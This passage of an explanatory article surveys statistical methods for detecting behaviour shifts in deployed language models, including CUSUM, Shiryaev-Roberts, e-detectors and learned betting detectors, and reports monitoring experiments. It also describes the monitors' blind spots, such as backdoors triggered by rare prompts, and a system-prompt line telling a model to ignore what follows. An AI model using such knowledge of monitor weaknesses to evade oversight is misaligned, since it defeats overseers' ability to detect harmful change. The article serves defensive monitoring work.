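To use CUSUM, the company has to choose the new distribution in advance, and a poor choice can make detection much slower. With the detector set for 15 percent, the total rises on average only if more than about 9 percent of answers are flagged. Suppose the true rate goes from 5 to 8 percent, a large change that makes flattery 60 percent more common. Each answer then lowers the total by 0.014 on average, so the total keeps returning to zero. An alarm comes only when many flagged answers happen to fall close together, which takes roughly 8,000 answers on average.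 A detector set for 8 percent would need about 1,700.

The table gives first-order delays, in answers, for three detectors with a threshold of 13.8. A dash means the total tends to fall, so the formula gives no delay.

| True rate after the shift | Detector set for 6% | Detector set for 8% | Detector set for 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 14,000 | – | – |
| 8% | 2,800 | 1,700 | – |
| 15% | 750 | 320 | 200 |
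| 30% | 290 | 120 | 55 |

Setting the detector for a small shift is safer because it will eventually react to larger ones too, though slowly. The detector set for 6 percent takes almost four times as long as necessary to detect a rise to 15 percent.

All three detectors would also miss a drop in the rate of flattering answers. If an update made the model colder and the rate fell to 1 percent, their totals would stay near zero. To catch shifts in both directions, the company needs a second CUSUM set to detect a lower rate.

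It can also run several CUSUMs side by side, each set for a different rate, and investigate when any of them raises an alarm. More detectors mean more chances of a false alarm, but with three detectors, raising each threshold by ln 3, or about 1.1, restores the original guarantee. The higher threshold adds only about 16 answers to the delay in detecting a rise to 15 percent.

### The Shiryaev-Roberts statistic

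CUSUM bases its decision on the single most favorable starting point. The Shiryaev-Roberts statistic adds up the likelihood ratios for all possible starting points instead, so evidence spread over several plausible change points still counts. It too has a simple rule:

Rₜ = (1 + Rₜ₋₁) × Λₜ, with R₀ = 0

Here Λ is the likelihood ratio of the newest score. In the flattery example, we add 1 to the previous value of R, then multiply by 3 if the answer is flagged or by 0.895 if it isn't. The detector raises an alarm when R reaches a threshold A.

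*State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (Polunchenko and Tartakovsky, 2011) traces the statistic to a Bayesian treatment of the problem. In the early 1960s, Albert Shiryaev treated the change point as random, with the same small probability p of a change at every observation. Bayes's rule then gives the probability that the change has already happened. Shiryaev proved that raising an alarm when this probability passes a threshold minimizes the average delay for a given chance of a false alarm.

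Shiryaev's statistic requires p, which is usually unknown. A company might guess how often its updates go wrong, but it would have little data to base the guess on. As p approaches zero, the statistic becomes R, which doesn't contain p. S. W. Roberts arrived at R independently in 1966.

Its false alarm guarantee is even simpler than CUSUM's. While the model's behavior doesn't change, the average value of R after t observations is exactly t, because each observation adds one new dollar to a fair game. R therefore takes at least one million observations, on average, to reach a threshold of one million.

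This guarantee is often much closer to the actual average run length than CUSUM's. For a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, Moustakides and colleagues calculated the thresholds that give an average run length of 10,000. The Shiryaev-Roberts threshold was 9,434, so its guarantee was only about 6 percent too low. The CUSUM threshold guaranteed only 49. An analyst who sets thresholds from the guarantees instead of simulations would therefore detect small shifts considerably faster with Shiryaev-Roberts.

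If the thresholds give both methods the same true run length, the better choice depends on when the change happens. The next table gives average delays, in observations, for an average run length of 10,000. In the "distant change" columns, the change happens after the monitor has been running for a very long time, restarting after every false alarm.

| Shift, in standard deviations | CUSUM, worst case | Shiryaev-Roberts, worst case | CUSUM, distant change | Shiryaev-Roberts, distant change |
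|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5,637 | 7,227 | 4,713 | 3,961 |
| 0.1 | 605 | 684 | 531 | 516 |
| 0.5 | 48.6 | 52.3 | 45.5 | 44.9 |
| 1 | 14.8 | 15.7 | 14.3 | 14.2 |

CUSUM detects changes faster in the worst case, but Shiryaev-Roberts is faster, and provably optimal, when the change comes long after monitoring begins. A company that watches a model for months and restarts the monitor after each false alarm is closer to the second case. The difference between the two methods is slight except for the smallest shifts, and an error of one percentage point in the baseline would probably matter more.

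Shiryaev-Roberts has a longer worst-case delay because R starts at zero and takes time to build up. According to Polunchenko and Tartakovsky, variants that start from a well-chosen positive value come extremely close to the best possible worst-case delay, at least by a measure that averages over the earlier scores.

### Searching over possible new rates

The generalized likelihood ratio (GLR) does not require us to choose one new rate in advance. For every possible starting point of the shift, it calculates the evidence using the new rate that best fits the scores since then. It is best suited to shifts of unknown size when we know the general form of the distribution, as we do for a stream of ones and zeros.

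In the flattery example, if a share q of the last n answers is flagged, the evidence is n times the divergence of q from 5 percent. A burst of 20 flagged answers among 100 gives about 14. A steady rate of 8 percent gives the same amount after about 1,700 answers. One detector can therefore catch a large shift quickly and a moderate one more slowly.

Fitting the rate to the data makes false alarms more likely at any given threshold, because even a chance cluster of flagged answers fits some higher rate very well. The guarantee of eʰ no longer holds, so an analyst has to find a higher threshold by theory or simulation. Xie and colleagues describe a related method that takes a weighted average of the likelihood ratios over all possible new rates instead of using the best-fitting one.

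GLR also needs much more computation than CUSUM. As Wang and Xie explain, CUSUM can discard old scores, but GLR generally has to reconsider every past point where the shift could have started whenever a new score arrives, so the work per score keeps growing. For simple streams, including streams of ones and zeros, newer algorithms reduce the work per score so that it grows roughly with the logarithm of the stream's length.

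The usual remedy is a window-limited GLR, which considers only starting points within the last w scores. The window must be long enough to accumulate sufficient evidence of the smallest important shift. Wang and Xie put the minimum length at ln(average run length) divided by the divergence for that shift, which is also the formula for the delay. With an average run length of one million, the company needs a window of about 200 answers to detect a rise to 15 percent and about 14,000 to detect a rise to 6 percent.

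*GLR Control Charts for Monitoring a Proportion* (2011) develops window-limited charts of this kind for factories, where the stream records whether each item is defective. The charts are meant to detect a wide range of lasting increases in the defect rate, which is the same statistical problem as detecting a rise in flattering answers.

### Moving averages and batch charts

The exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, is probably the easiest detector to explain to a product team, because its value is an estimate of the current average score. Each new score x updates the average Z by

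Zₜ = λxₜ + (1 − λ)Zₜ₋₁

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly old scores lose weight. The alarm comes when Z moves too far from the baseline average. The company doesn't have to specify how the scores will behave after a change, although its choice of λ still favors some shifts over others.

With λ = 0.01 and a baseline of 5 percent, the average typically varies by about 1.5 percentage points by chance. If the true rate rises to 15 percent, the average reaches about 11 percent after 100 answers, far outside its normal range. But a rise to 6 percent would be too small to distinguish from chance variation. Setting λ to 0.001 reduces the chance variation to about half a percentage point and makes the small rise visible, but the average then needs 1,000 answers to move about two-thirds of the way to the new rate.

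Roberts introduced EWMA in 1959 and found it useful for detecting small shifts in an average. It has no guarantee as simple as CUSUM's. Lucas and Saccucci, in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes*, calculate its run lengths numerically by treating the moving average as a Markov chain, a process whose next value depends only on the present one.

The older Shewhart chart, from the 1920s, uses only the latest score or batch of scores. A team that compares each day's flattery rate with the baseline and ignores all previous days is using one. The chart is good at catching a large shift immediately, and Xie and colleagues report that a likelihood-based version gives the best possible chance of detecting a change at the very observation where it occurs. For small shifts, a Shewhart chart is usually slower than CUSUM because it ignores earlier evidence, even when the previous day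 was also slightly unusual.

### How close practice comes to the limit

All the delays above assume that the detector has the right distributions. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) measured how much is lost when it doesn't. The study looked for the point within a single answer where a language model begins to make things up.

The data came from RAGTruth, a collection of model-written texts in which people marked the hallucinated passages. The test set had 2,700 texts, 943 of them with at least one hallucination. For each token (a word or piece of a word), Itkin computed 33 numbers, including statistics of the text and the probabilities that the model assigned to its words. The change point was the first hallucinated token. Itkin set the detectors to an average run length of about 100 tokens.

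Itkin estimated the divergence between hallucinated and faithful tokens at 3.5 per token, which puts the lower limit on delay at ln 100 / 3.5, or about 1.3 tokens. A CUSUM that modeled the 33 numbers as independent and normally distributed took about 41 tokens. The numbers don't fit that model, so the detector miscalculated the evidence it was adding up. Using more of the numbers made the detector worse, because each one added its own modeling error.

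Itkin's best detector used a recurrent neural network, which reads tokens in order and carries information forward. The network learned from labeled examples to estimate how likely each token was to be hallucinated, and a CUSUM added up its estimates. Among the hallucinations it caught, the average delay was 11.5 tokens, compared with 13.4 for the network without the explicit CUSUM.

Most of the improvement came from better scores, and much less from adding them up over time. A linear classifier that judged each token separately took 30.8 tokens to detect the shift. A more flexible classifier, also without memory, saved 12.9 tokens. Adding a CUSUM saved another 4.5. The network's use of context saved a further 1.9, but that difference could be due to chance.

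The average delay of 11.5 tokens covers only the hallucinations that the detector caught, which were 24 percent of the total. The network without the CUSUM caught 30 percent. When Itkin counted each miss as a delay lasting to the end of the text, the average rose to between 56 and 66 tokens. Even these results depended on allowing roughly one false alarm per text, since the average run length was 100 tokens and the texts averaged about 120. The hallucinated passages averaged about 11 tokens, so many of the alarms must have come after the passage had ended.

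The limit of 1.3 tokens is uncertain. Itkin calculated it from the bell-curve model that worked badly as a detector. A different method estimated the divergence at 2.8 per token, which gives a limit of about 1.6 tokens. The true limit is probably higher than both figures, because neighboring tokens share information and so provide less evidence than independent tokens would. The formula is also least reliable for short run lengths such as 100.

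Itkin traced much of the remaining gap to the learned score, which captured only 0.78 of the estimated 3.5 units of evidence per token. That shortfall alone would raise the expected delay from 1.3 tokens to 5.9. Recalibrating the network's confidence could not help, because multiplying every score by the same number leaves the delay unchanged once the threshold is adjusted to match. Itkin also added a measure of how much repeated answers to the same prompt contradicted each other. This provided new information, but the network's score did not reflect it, and detection was no faster.

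## What if nobody knows in advance how the behavior will change?

Even when nobody can predict how a model will change, a company can monitor it by betting against the claim that it has stayed the same. CUSUM needs the complete distribution of scores both before and after the change. A company that worries about flattery can guess at both distributions, but not for a fault that nobody has imagined, such as the Thai characters that appeared in Claude's answers to English questions in 2025. Betting methods replace the two distributions with a game that nobody can expect to win while the model stays the same. The bets can be on any kind of change, and a large profit is evidence that something has changed.

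### Testing by betting

Suppose a judge model rates each answer for flattery from 0 to 1, and the ratings average 0.2. A gambler who suspects that flattery has increased starts with $1 and bets on every answer. A rating of x multiplies the gambler's money by

1 + λ(x − 0.2)

where λ is the size of the bet. With λ = 0.5, a rating of 0.8 turns $1 into $1.30, and a rating of 0 turns it into 90 cents.

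While the ratings still average 0.2, the multiplier averages exactly 1, so the gambler can't expect to gain. This is true for any distribution with that average, whereas CUSUM would need the whole distribution. The gambler may also change λ from one answer to the next, based on anything that has happened so far, and the game stays fair as long as the gambler fixes each bet before seeing the answer. If the average rating rises to 0.4, the multiplier averages 1.1, and the money tends to grow exponentially.

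Statisticians call the gambler's running total a wealth process. It is an e-process if its expected value is at most $1 no matter when the gambler stops. Under Ville's inequality, from 1939, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α and triggers a false alarm is then at most α. For example, the chance of turning $1 into $20 is at most 5 percent. This limit holds however long the game lasts, so an analyst can check the wealth after every answer without the false alarms that accumulate when a significance test is repeated daily. CUSUM's guarantee rests on the same fact about fair games.

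### Comparing an old model with a new one

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, use such a game to find out whether a model behaves differently from an earlier version. They send each prompt to both models and score both answers for the same trait, from 0 to 1. A small neural network φ then turns each score into a stake. If b is the old model's score and b′ the new model's, the pair multiplies the wealth by

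(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε

The number ε is a tolerance for small changes. With ε = 0, the test checks for any difference. In that case, if the two models behave alike, φ(b) and φ(b′) have the same average, so the multiplier averages 1. The network's outputs lie between −½ and ½, so the wealth can't become negative.

After each batch of prompts, the network trains on all the pairs so far to make the wealth grow as fast as possible. If the new model is more toxic, the network learns to give high outputs to low toxicity scores. An output of 0.2 for the old model's answer and −0.1 for the new model's would then raise the wealth by 30 percent. The network could also learn to detect that the new model's scores have become more extreme in both directions with no change in their average. The analyst has to choose the trait but doesn't have to predict how its distribution will change.

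An auditor may not care about tiny differences. Richter and colleagues define the distance between two models as the largest average gap between φ(b) and φ(b′) that any permitted network could produce. If this distance is no more than ε, the top of the fraction averages at most 1 + ε, which is never more than e^ε. Dividing by e^ε therefore makes the game fair, or slightly unfavorable, for every model within the tolerance. The auditor declares a change when the wealth reaches 1/α, or $20 at the 5 percent level.

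To try the test, the researchers fine-tuned three small open models, Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral, on harmful answers and saved ten versions of each during training. They scored the models' text with Perspective API, a toxicity classifier, and compared each altered version with its original 48 times, using up to 2,000 prompts each time. Even for the versions of Llama 3 closest to the original, the test detected the change in almost 80 percent of runs. It needed fewer prompts, typically hundreds, for versions that differed more from the original.

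They measured false alarms by comparing each original model with itself, using different random seeds. In 24 runs per model, with up to 4,000 prompts each, the betting test raised one false alarm for Llama 3 and none for Gemma or Mistral. An ordinary significance test, repeated after every batch of 25 prompts, raised two for Llama 3, two for Gemma and none for Mistral. The difference between one false alarm and four in 72 runs could easily be chance. A better reason to trust the betting test is Ville's inequality, which limits the probability of a false alarm however often the test is checked.

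Richter and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3 on five sets of ordinary tasks, such as mathematics, translation and describing computer code. All five versions became more toxic, although none of the training was about toxicity. One became more toxic than a version of Llama 3 tuned to refuse fewer requests. The researchers set the tolerance, ε, to 0.0038, the distance they had measured after changing only settings such as the randomness of Llama 3's word choice. The test then flagged all five versions in every run. As intended, it flagged fewer of them when the tolerance was larger.

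A badly chosen tolerance can hide an important change. In a translation test, the researchers set the tolerance, ε, to the distance Llama 3 moved when they added worked examples to its prompts. The examples made little difference to a small Llama 3 model, so ε was small, and the test almost always distinguished the model from a better translator, Aya, within 100 prompts. For a much larger Llama 3 model, the examples raised the average translation score from 0.079 to 0.121. This made ε so large that the test found no difference in up to 600 prompts between this model without examples and a larger Aya, which scored 0.123. The estimated distance between two models can also keep rising as the network gets more data, so a tolerance estimated from a small sample may be too strict for a long test.

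The paired design is especially useful for monitoring because both models answer the same prompts, so a change in what users ask for can't cause an alarm. But the auditor needs access to the old model, or a large store of its answers, and companies often withdraw old versions. The auditor also needs a way to score the trait being tested. Random errors in the scores slowed detection but didn't lower the share of changes the test eventually found. The test would probably miss a backdoor, a hidden behavior that only a rare kind of prompt sets off, because an ordinary sample of prompts would seldom trigger it.

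### Why one long bet reacts slowly

In these experiments the two models differed from the first prompt onward, but a monitor of a deployed model may have to run for months before the behavior changes, and a single gambler typically loses most of their money in that time. A gambler who wins 50 percent and then loses 50 percent has 75 cents left from each dollar, even though the game is fair. The average wealth stays at $1 only because a few very lucky gamblers make up for everyone else's losses. When the change comes, a typical gambler has to win back the lost money before reaching the threshold.

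Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, describe this as a well-known weakness of tests that wait for a single bet to reach a threshold. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, analyze a case in which the detection delay is at least about 9 percent of the time before the change. After a million unchanged scores, such a test would need at least about 90,000 more to detect the change. In one of their simulations, when the change came latest, the median delay was about 350 times as long as with a method that kept starting new bets.

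Richter and colleagues' network would have another handicap in a long stream. It trains on all earlier pairs, so just after a change, when examples of the new behavior would be most useful, nearly all its training data would still show the old behavior.

### Starting a new bet at every moment

The solution is to start a new bet with one dollar at every observation. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) calls the combined wealth of all these bets an e-detector. Bets started before the change may have lost nearly everything, but the bet started just after it begins with a full dollar.

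It isn't necessary to keep a separate account for each bet. If all of them make the same return r on the newest observation, the total M follows the rule

Mₜ = (1 + Mₜ₋₁)(1 + λrₜ), with M₀ = 0

We add a dollar and then multiply the total by the latest result. This is the Shiryaev-Roberts rule with 1 + λr in place of the likelihood ratio, so we no longer need to know the two distributions. An e-detector can also follow CUSUM and use only the most successful bet. Shin and colleagues recommend summing all the bets when both methods would use the same threshold, because the sum is always at least as large as the largest bet and so never raises the alarm later.

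The next table continues the flattery example, with λ = 0.5 and r equal to the rating minus 0.2. The change comes after the third answer.

| Answer | Rating | r | 1 + λr | One bet since the start | E-detector, M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.95 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 2.80 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.13 | 4.75 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.30 | 1.47 | 7.48 |
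| 6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.20 | 1.76 | 10.17 |

A total of 10 after six answers is no cause for alarm, since M rises by 1 per answer on average even when nothing has changed. But if r stayed at 0.5, M would pass 1,000 at the 25th answer, 22 answers after the change. If the quiet period had been much longer, the single bet might have shrunk to a millionth of a dollar. It would then need 76 answers like those after the change to reach even $20, while the e-detector would need at most 24 to reach 1,000.

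As with Shiryaev-Roberts, the average run length is guaranteed to be at least the threshold, because a fair game can't be expected to return more than the one dollar put in per observation. Shin and colleagues use this limit to define an e-detector as a process whose expected value at any stopping time is at most the expected number of observations up to that time.

Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, shows that the limit on early false alarms also holds when the length of the monitoring period isn't fixed in advance. The chance of a false alarm during the period is at most the period's expected length divided by the threshold. Suppose a company takes one reading a day and monitors each model until it releases the next, which takes 50 days on average. With a threshold of 1,000, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5 percent, even if the company chooses the release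 date in response to the readings. Ramdas also proves that every alarm rule with this property is equivalent to some e-detector with a threshold, so a company that wants this protection loses nothing by considering only e-detectors.

The stricter guarantee limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. To meet it, the new bets must keep shrinking so that they never cost more than $1 in total.

Shin and colleagues demonstrate their method on the point differences in the Cleveland Cavaliers' basketball games. They assumed only that no game would end with a gap of more than 80 points and that the team's average before the change was −1 or worse, without modeling how the differences were distributed. They aimed to detect an average above +1, with an average run length of at least 1,000 games. The alarm came during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team. Before that, the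 team's form could vary from season to season without invalidating the guarantee, as long as the expected difference stayed at −1 or below.

An average of several e-detectors is also an e-detector, so a company can bet on more flattery, less flattery, more refusals and so on at the same time. If just one of ten equal bets succeeds, it has to reach ten times the threshold. At the growth rate in the flattery example, that takes only about ten more answers.

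All these bets still require knowing the baseline average. Saha and Ramdas avoid this by running one e-detector for each possible baseline average and tracking the smallest total. An alarm then means that no constant average explains the whole stream well. The stream must include enough observations from before the change, because the detector has nothing else to compare the new ones with.

### Ranking outputs by how strange they are

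Conformal test martingales are another way to bet without knowing the baseline. The analyst chooses a score for how strange an output is, such as its distance from typical outputs. The monitor ranks each new output by this score among all the outputs so far. If nothing has changed, the newest output is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, whatever the distribution of the scores. A gambler can therefore bet that new outputs will keep landing near the top or the bottom, and can expect to profit only if the stream of outputs has changed.

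Detection speed depends on how strangeness is measured. Vovk and colleagues trained several programs to predict the quality of white wines, then switched the stream to red wines. With one program, ranking the wines by prediction error gave a median delay of 142 wines. When they ignored the sign of the error, the delay rose to 562. When they measured how much each wine differed from the nearest wine in the training data, the delay was 27. In some runs the evidence of a change eventually stopped growing, because the red wines had become part of the comparison and no longer looked strange.

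Bhattacharyya and Ramdas combine the ranking with a new bet at every moment. Their detector also learns from recent ranks which ones have become more common, and bets on those. They prove that, for changes that come late in the stream, its delay approaches Lorden's limit for a detector given both distributions in advance. But the proof concerns very long streams, and their simulations used a simpler version that does not learn from the ranks.

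They also prove that some early changes are impossible to detect reliably. If the behavior changes after ten answers, a monitor that has no other information about the baseline has only ten examples of the old behavior. The stream of answers is then hard to distinguish from one in which the new behavior was there all along.

In another variant, Prinster and colleagues weight past data so that the monitor can adapt to mild changes in the inputs and still react quickly to harmful ones.

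### A detector that learns what to look for

Every fixed measure of change involves a compromise. A narrow one, such as a flattery rating, is sensitive to one shift and may miss all others. A broad one, such as the distance from a typical answer, reacts a little to many shifts but strongly to few. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, avoid choosing by letting the detector revise its idea of the change as data arrives. In their experiments, it handles each new observation as follows:

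1. It looks back over the past observations for the most likely change point and trains a classifier to distinguish the observations after that point from those before it.
2. When the next observation arrives, it computes the classifier's output and subtracts the average output for a calibration set. The difference is the return r.
3. It updates M by the rule above, with λ = 0.5, and raises an alarm if M has reached the threshold.

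If nothing has changed, the supposed change point is meaningless, so the classifier's output for the next observation should on average be no higher than its output for the calibration set. If the behavior has changed, the classifier learns to recognize the change, and the bets start to win.

To keep the game fair, the classifier may use only past observations and must not use the calibration set. If it used the newest observation before the bet, it could give that observation a high output even if the behavior hadn't changed. If it used the calibration set, it could memorize those texts and give them low outputs, and everything new would then look like evidence of a change.

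Zhou and colleagues tried several ways of representing the data for the classifier. One was to use embeddings, lists of several hundred numbers that a neural network produces to represent the content of a text or image. An embedding-based detector can respond to many kinds of change, but its alarm doesn't identify what changed.

A second version uses concepts expressed in words. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, lists key phrases for each past observation. A program then groups the phrases into topics and finds those whose frequency has changed most. The model turns these topics into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a restaurant review mentions the atmosphere, and answers them for every observation. The detector bets on up to four of the questions. A third version, the ensemble, averages the totals of the embedding and concept detectors.

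The researchers compared these detectors with conformal ones whose measures of strangeness stayed fixed. All the detectors used a calibration set of only 30 observations. In the first three streams below, the researchers created the change by choosing more reviews or pictures with a certain feature. The fourth stream used clinical notes from before and after a real software update.

| Stream | Change | Fastest | Also tested |
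|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Mentions of ambiance rise from 52% to 88% | Concepts | Ensemble second |
| Bird photographs | Yellow bills rise from 17% to 64% | Ensemble | Concepts second |
| Bird photographs | White crowns rise from 30% to 95% | Ensemble | Concepts second |
| Hospital notes | The vendor updates the model | Ensemble and embeddings | Concepts slower |

In the restaurant reviews, the concept detector soon found the right question and was only slightly slower than a detector that used the true difference between the old and new reviews. One of the fixed detectors was slow even though the researchers had given it a written description of the right concept, reviews that mention ambiance. It measured change along a direction in embedding space, and a short description turned out to be a poor way to specify that direction.

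On the bird photographs, the embedding detector was about as fast as a fixed detector that looked for yellow bills. For white crowns, all the learning detectors clearly beat the fixed ones. The concept detector often tested for white crowns, but sometimes it tested for the opposite, a dark head. It can detect the change with either test, but an engineer looking for the cause could misread the second.

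The hospital test most closely resembles monitoring a deployed chatbot. At the University of California, San Francisco, an AI scribe drafts clinical notes and doctors correct them. The vendor updated the model on February 25, 2026, and disclosed little beyond the date. Zhou and colleagues collected the rheumatology department's notes for 60 days before and after the update, and gave the detectors a list of the doctors' edits to each draft.

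This time the concept detector was slower than embeddings alone. The update had shortened the drafts and changed their whole structure, which changed the embeddings a lot, and no single question captured the shift. But the concept detector's questions were more useful afterwards. In one stream, the share of notes from which doctors removed unnecessary or redundant material fell from 91 to 68 percent. This was consistent with comments from many of the rheumatologists that the update had improved the notes. The hospital's AI team also found these results easier to act on.

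The alarm was correct even though the change was an improvement. This kind of detector can show that the notes have changed, and perhaps how, but someone still has to judge whether the change is harmful. It also can't tell from the edits alone whether the scribe changed or the doctors did, since the doctors might have started checking the notes less carefully.

Running the language model cost a median of about $2 for a stream of restaurant reviews and $14 for a stream of hospital notes. These streams had at most 350 observations. The model has to answer each new question for every past observation, so the cost would rise steeply for a chatbot with thousands of conversations a day. A company could apply the method to a small sample of conversations, but it would then take more hours to detect a shift.

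The experiments were also fairly easy because the artificial shifts were large and every change came after only 50 or 100 observations. They don't show how well the detectors would work after months without a change, when far more points in the data could look like a change by chance.

### Where the guarantees can fail

The false alarm guarantee of Zhou and colleagues is only asymptotic, meaning that the average run length reaches its target as the calibration set becomes infinitely large. It doesn't bound the average run length for a set of 30. In simulations with sets of 10 to 1,000 observations, the average run length was above the target in every case except a set of 10 with a target of 10,000. A company that wants no more than one false alarm in a million conversations would be far outside the tested range. The researchers also didn't run the concept detector on unchanged streams because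 it would have cost too much. They argue that it should behave like the other detectors because it differs only in its choice of features.

A small calibration set can be unrepresentative by chance. Suppose the answer to some fixed question is yes for half of all ordinary outputs. Almost one in five calibration sets of 30 outputs will have 12 or fewer yeses. With 12, each new output brings an average return of 0.1 even though nothing has changed, and with λ = 0.5 and a threshold of 1,000, a false alarm will probably occur within a few hundred outputs. An average run length taken over many calibration sets can hide this problem, because the sets that err in the other direction hardly ever cause an alarm. Those sets may also explain why a fixed measure had average run lengths far above the target in the simulations. A detector that keeps changing its classifier is less exposed to one persistent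 error, but a larger calibration set is still an easy precaution.

The calibration set can also become unrepresentative over time. If a company collects it on weekdays, and people have more personal conversations on weekends, a detector that searches for any difference will eventually find this one. Detectors that can learn more freely can also detect more harmless changes. The paired prompts of Richter and colleagues avoid this problem. With a single stream, the company would have to balance the calibration set across days and types of request, and replace it when usage changes.

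Zhou and colleagues also assume that observations are independent. A learning detector could win bets because answers in one long conversation resemble each other, even if the model has not changed. Taking one answer per user would remove much of the dependence. Betting requires only that no bet has a positive expected return given everything seen so far, which can hold even when observations are dependent. In the flattery example, that condition fails if one flattering answer makes the next answer more likely to flatter. Saha and Ramdas construct a detector for the simplest case of this kind, a stream of ones and zeros in which each value depends on the one before it.

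Finally, the concept detector relies on the language model that answers its questions. If the provider replaces that model without notice, the answers can change even if the monitored chatbot doesn't. Zhou and colleagues had the model judge each observation separately. They also repeated failed requests, because filling in default answers could have created a shift if failures became more frequent. Neither step protects against a new version of the model.

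## What should be measured in live conversations?

A company that wants to catch shifts in tone or values should have a judge model score a sample of conversations for a few named traits, and compare the scores of conversations on the same topic. Measures that need less computation, such as answer length, can cover every conversation, but they seldom reveal what has changed. All these measures have errors, and a change in those errors over time looks just like a shift in the model.

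### Word counts and sentiment

The scores that take the least compute come from counting words. A simple program can record an answer's length, its share of long words, or its sentiment, estimated from a dictionary of positive and negative words. The program always gives the same text the same score.

In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) tested whether such features can reveal that a company has replaced a model. They had five older OpenAI models each write 22,000 fictional reviews, news stories and tweets, then compared collections of these texts one feature at a time with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. This test measures the largest gap between two distributions, so it can detect a change in spread or shape as well as in the average.

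To find the smallest detectable change, researchers mixed texts by text-davinci-003 with texts by its successor, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, and compared pairs of collections with 11,000 texts each. Comparing word counts distinguished 97 percent of the pairs when the successor's share differed by 3 percentage points, but none when it differed by 2. Comparing sentiment distinguished every pair only when the difference reached 5 points. Word count probably worked better because the successor wrote about 2.7 times as much text. It would miss a new version that flattered users in answers of the usual length.

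Another experiment used the system prompt to change the tone. Llama 3 wrote 3,000 book reviews with a plain prompt, 3,000 with an added line calling it the darkest and saddest model ever, and 3,000 with a line calling it the brightest and happiest. Both lines began by telling the model to ignore what followed. The reviews looked much alike, but the average sentiment fell from 0.58 to 0.42 with the sad line and to 0.48 with the happy one, and the test easily distinguished both sets from the original. Since even the happy line lowered the score, an engineer could not have guessed the cause from the drop alone.

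Dima and colleagues compared finished collections, so they did not measure how long detection takes. The sad line moved sentiment by about 0.3 standard deviations. The scores don't follow a bell curve, but if they did, a CUSUM that averages one million reviews between false alarms would need about 300 reviews to detect that shift. The prompts also stayed the same throughout, whereas in live conversations, longer answers may only mean that users are asking harder questions.

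### Classifiers and refusal rates

A trained classifier, such as the toxicity classifier in Richter and colleagues' betting test, is a model that has learned to recognize one trait from labeled examples. It is usually much cheaper to run than a large judge model, and a company can store a copy that never changes. But it can misclassify kinds of text that weren't in its training data, and each new trait requires new labels.

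Refusals are easier to recognize than most traits, and a sudden rise in them directly affects users. But the refusal rate depends heavily on what people ask for, so it needs to be corrected for topic, as described below.

### Asking a judge model

A judge model can score any trait someone can describe in a written question, such as whether an answer praises the user without good reason. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) gives prices of about $1,560 per million calls for a strong judge and $195 for a cheap one, assuming each call reads about 600 tokens. Judging longer conversations would cost more.

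The question can also be open-ended. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) had Claude models read conversations with Claude and name the values that its answers expressed. From 700,000 conversations in one week of February 2025, they kept the 308,210 that called for subjective judgment and found 3,307 distinct values in them. Helpfulness appeared in 23.4 percent of these conversations, professionalism in 22.9 percent and transparency in 17.4 percent. People who checked 80 conversations agreed with the listed values in 98.8 percent of cases.

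This approach can find values that nobody thought to look for. A few conversations expressed "dominance" or "amorality", which helped the researchers find possible jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training). But three-quarters of the values appeared in fewer than 0.04 percent of conversations, which is too rare for changes to be detected quickly. By the first-order formula, a CUSUM with an average run length of one million would need about 90,000 conversations to detect a doubling in a value's frequency from 0.04 to 0.08 percent. Grouping related values makes changes easier to detect, and Huang and colleagues sorted theirs into 266 small groups and five large ones.

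Some of the values reflected the user's request more than the model. If a user asks for a prayer, the judge may list "religious devotion" among Claude's values, so a rise in such requests on a religious holiday could look like a change in Claude. The reviewers also found it hard to distinguish mild from strong support for a user's views. A monitor would work better with categories that people can reliably tell apart.

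Huang and colleagues measured values without trying to detect a change, and their data covered too short a period to show a trend. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026) applies a nearly identical question to models trained toward chosen values, but it doesn't monitor a stream either. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) compares the moral intensity of conversations across model generations and finds it highest for GPT-3.5 and lowest for GPT-4.1 Mini. Part of that difference may come from users raising different subjects with the two models.

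### Embeddings

Embeddings can reveal changes that no one has written a question to detect. *Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text* (Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues, 2023) uses them to sort baseline texts into clusters, then tracks the share of new texts nearest to each cluster. The method became more sensitive with more clusters, but gained little beyond six to ten. Several of the researchers worked for Fiddler AI, which sells monitoring software.

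Gupta and colleagues created the drift in two of their three datasets by changing how many texts came from certain topics or mentioned certain groups of people. Most of the newer embeddings responded well to these changes. That sensitivity is also a weakness for monitoring a model's behavior, because an answer's embedding reflects the subject the user chose. Gupta and colleagues measured the size of each drift but not how long an alarm would take. Zhou and colleagues' hospital notes are a better test of speed, and embeddings did well on them.

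### Reading traits inside the model

An operator with access to a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, can look for traits in them. Researchers take the average activations when a model displays a trait and subtract the average when it doesn't. The result is a direction, sometimes called a persona vector, and the position of a new answer's activations along that direction is the answer's behavior score. This takes very little extra computation because the model has already produced the activations.

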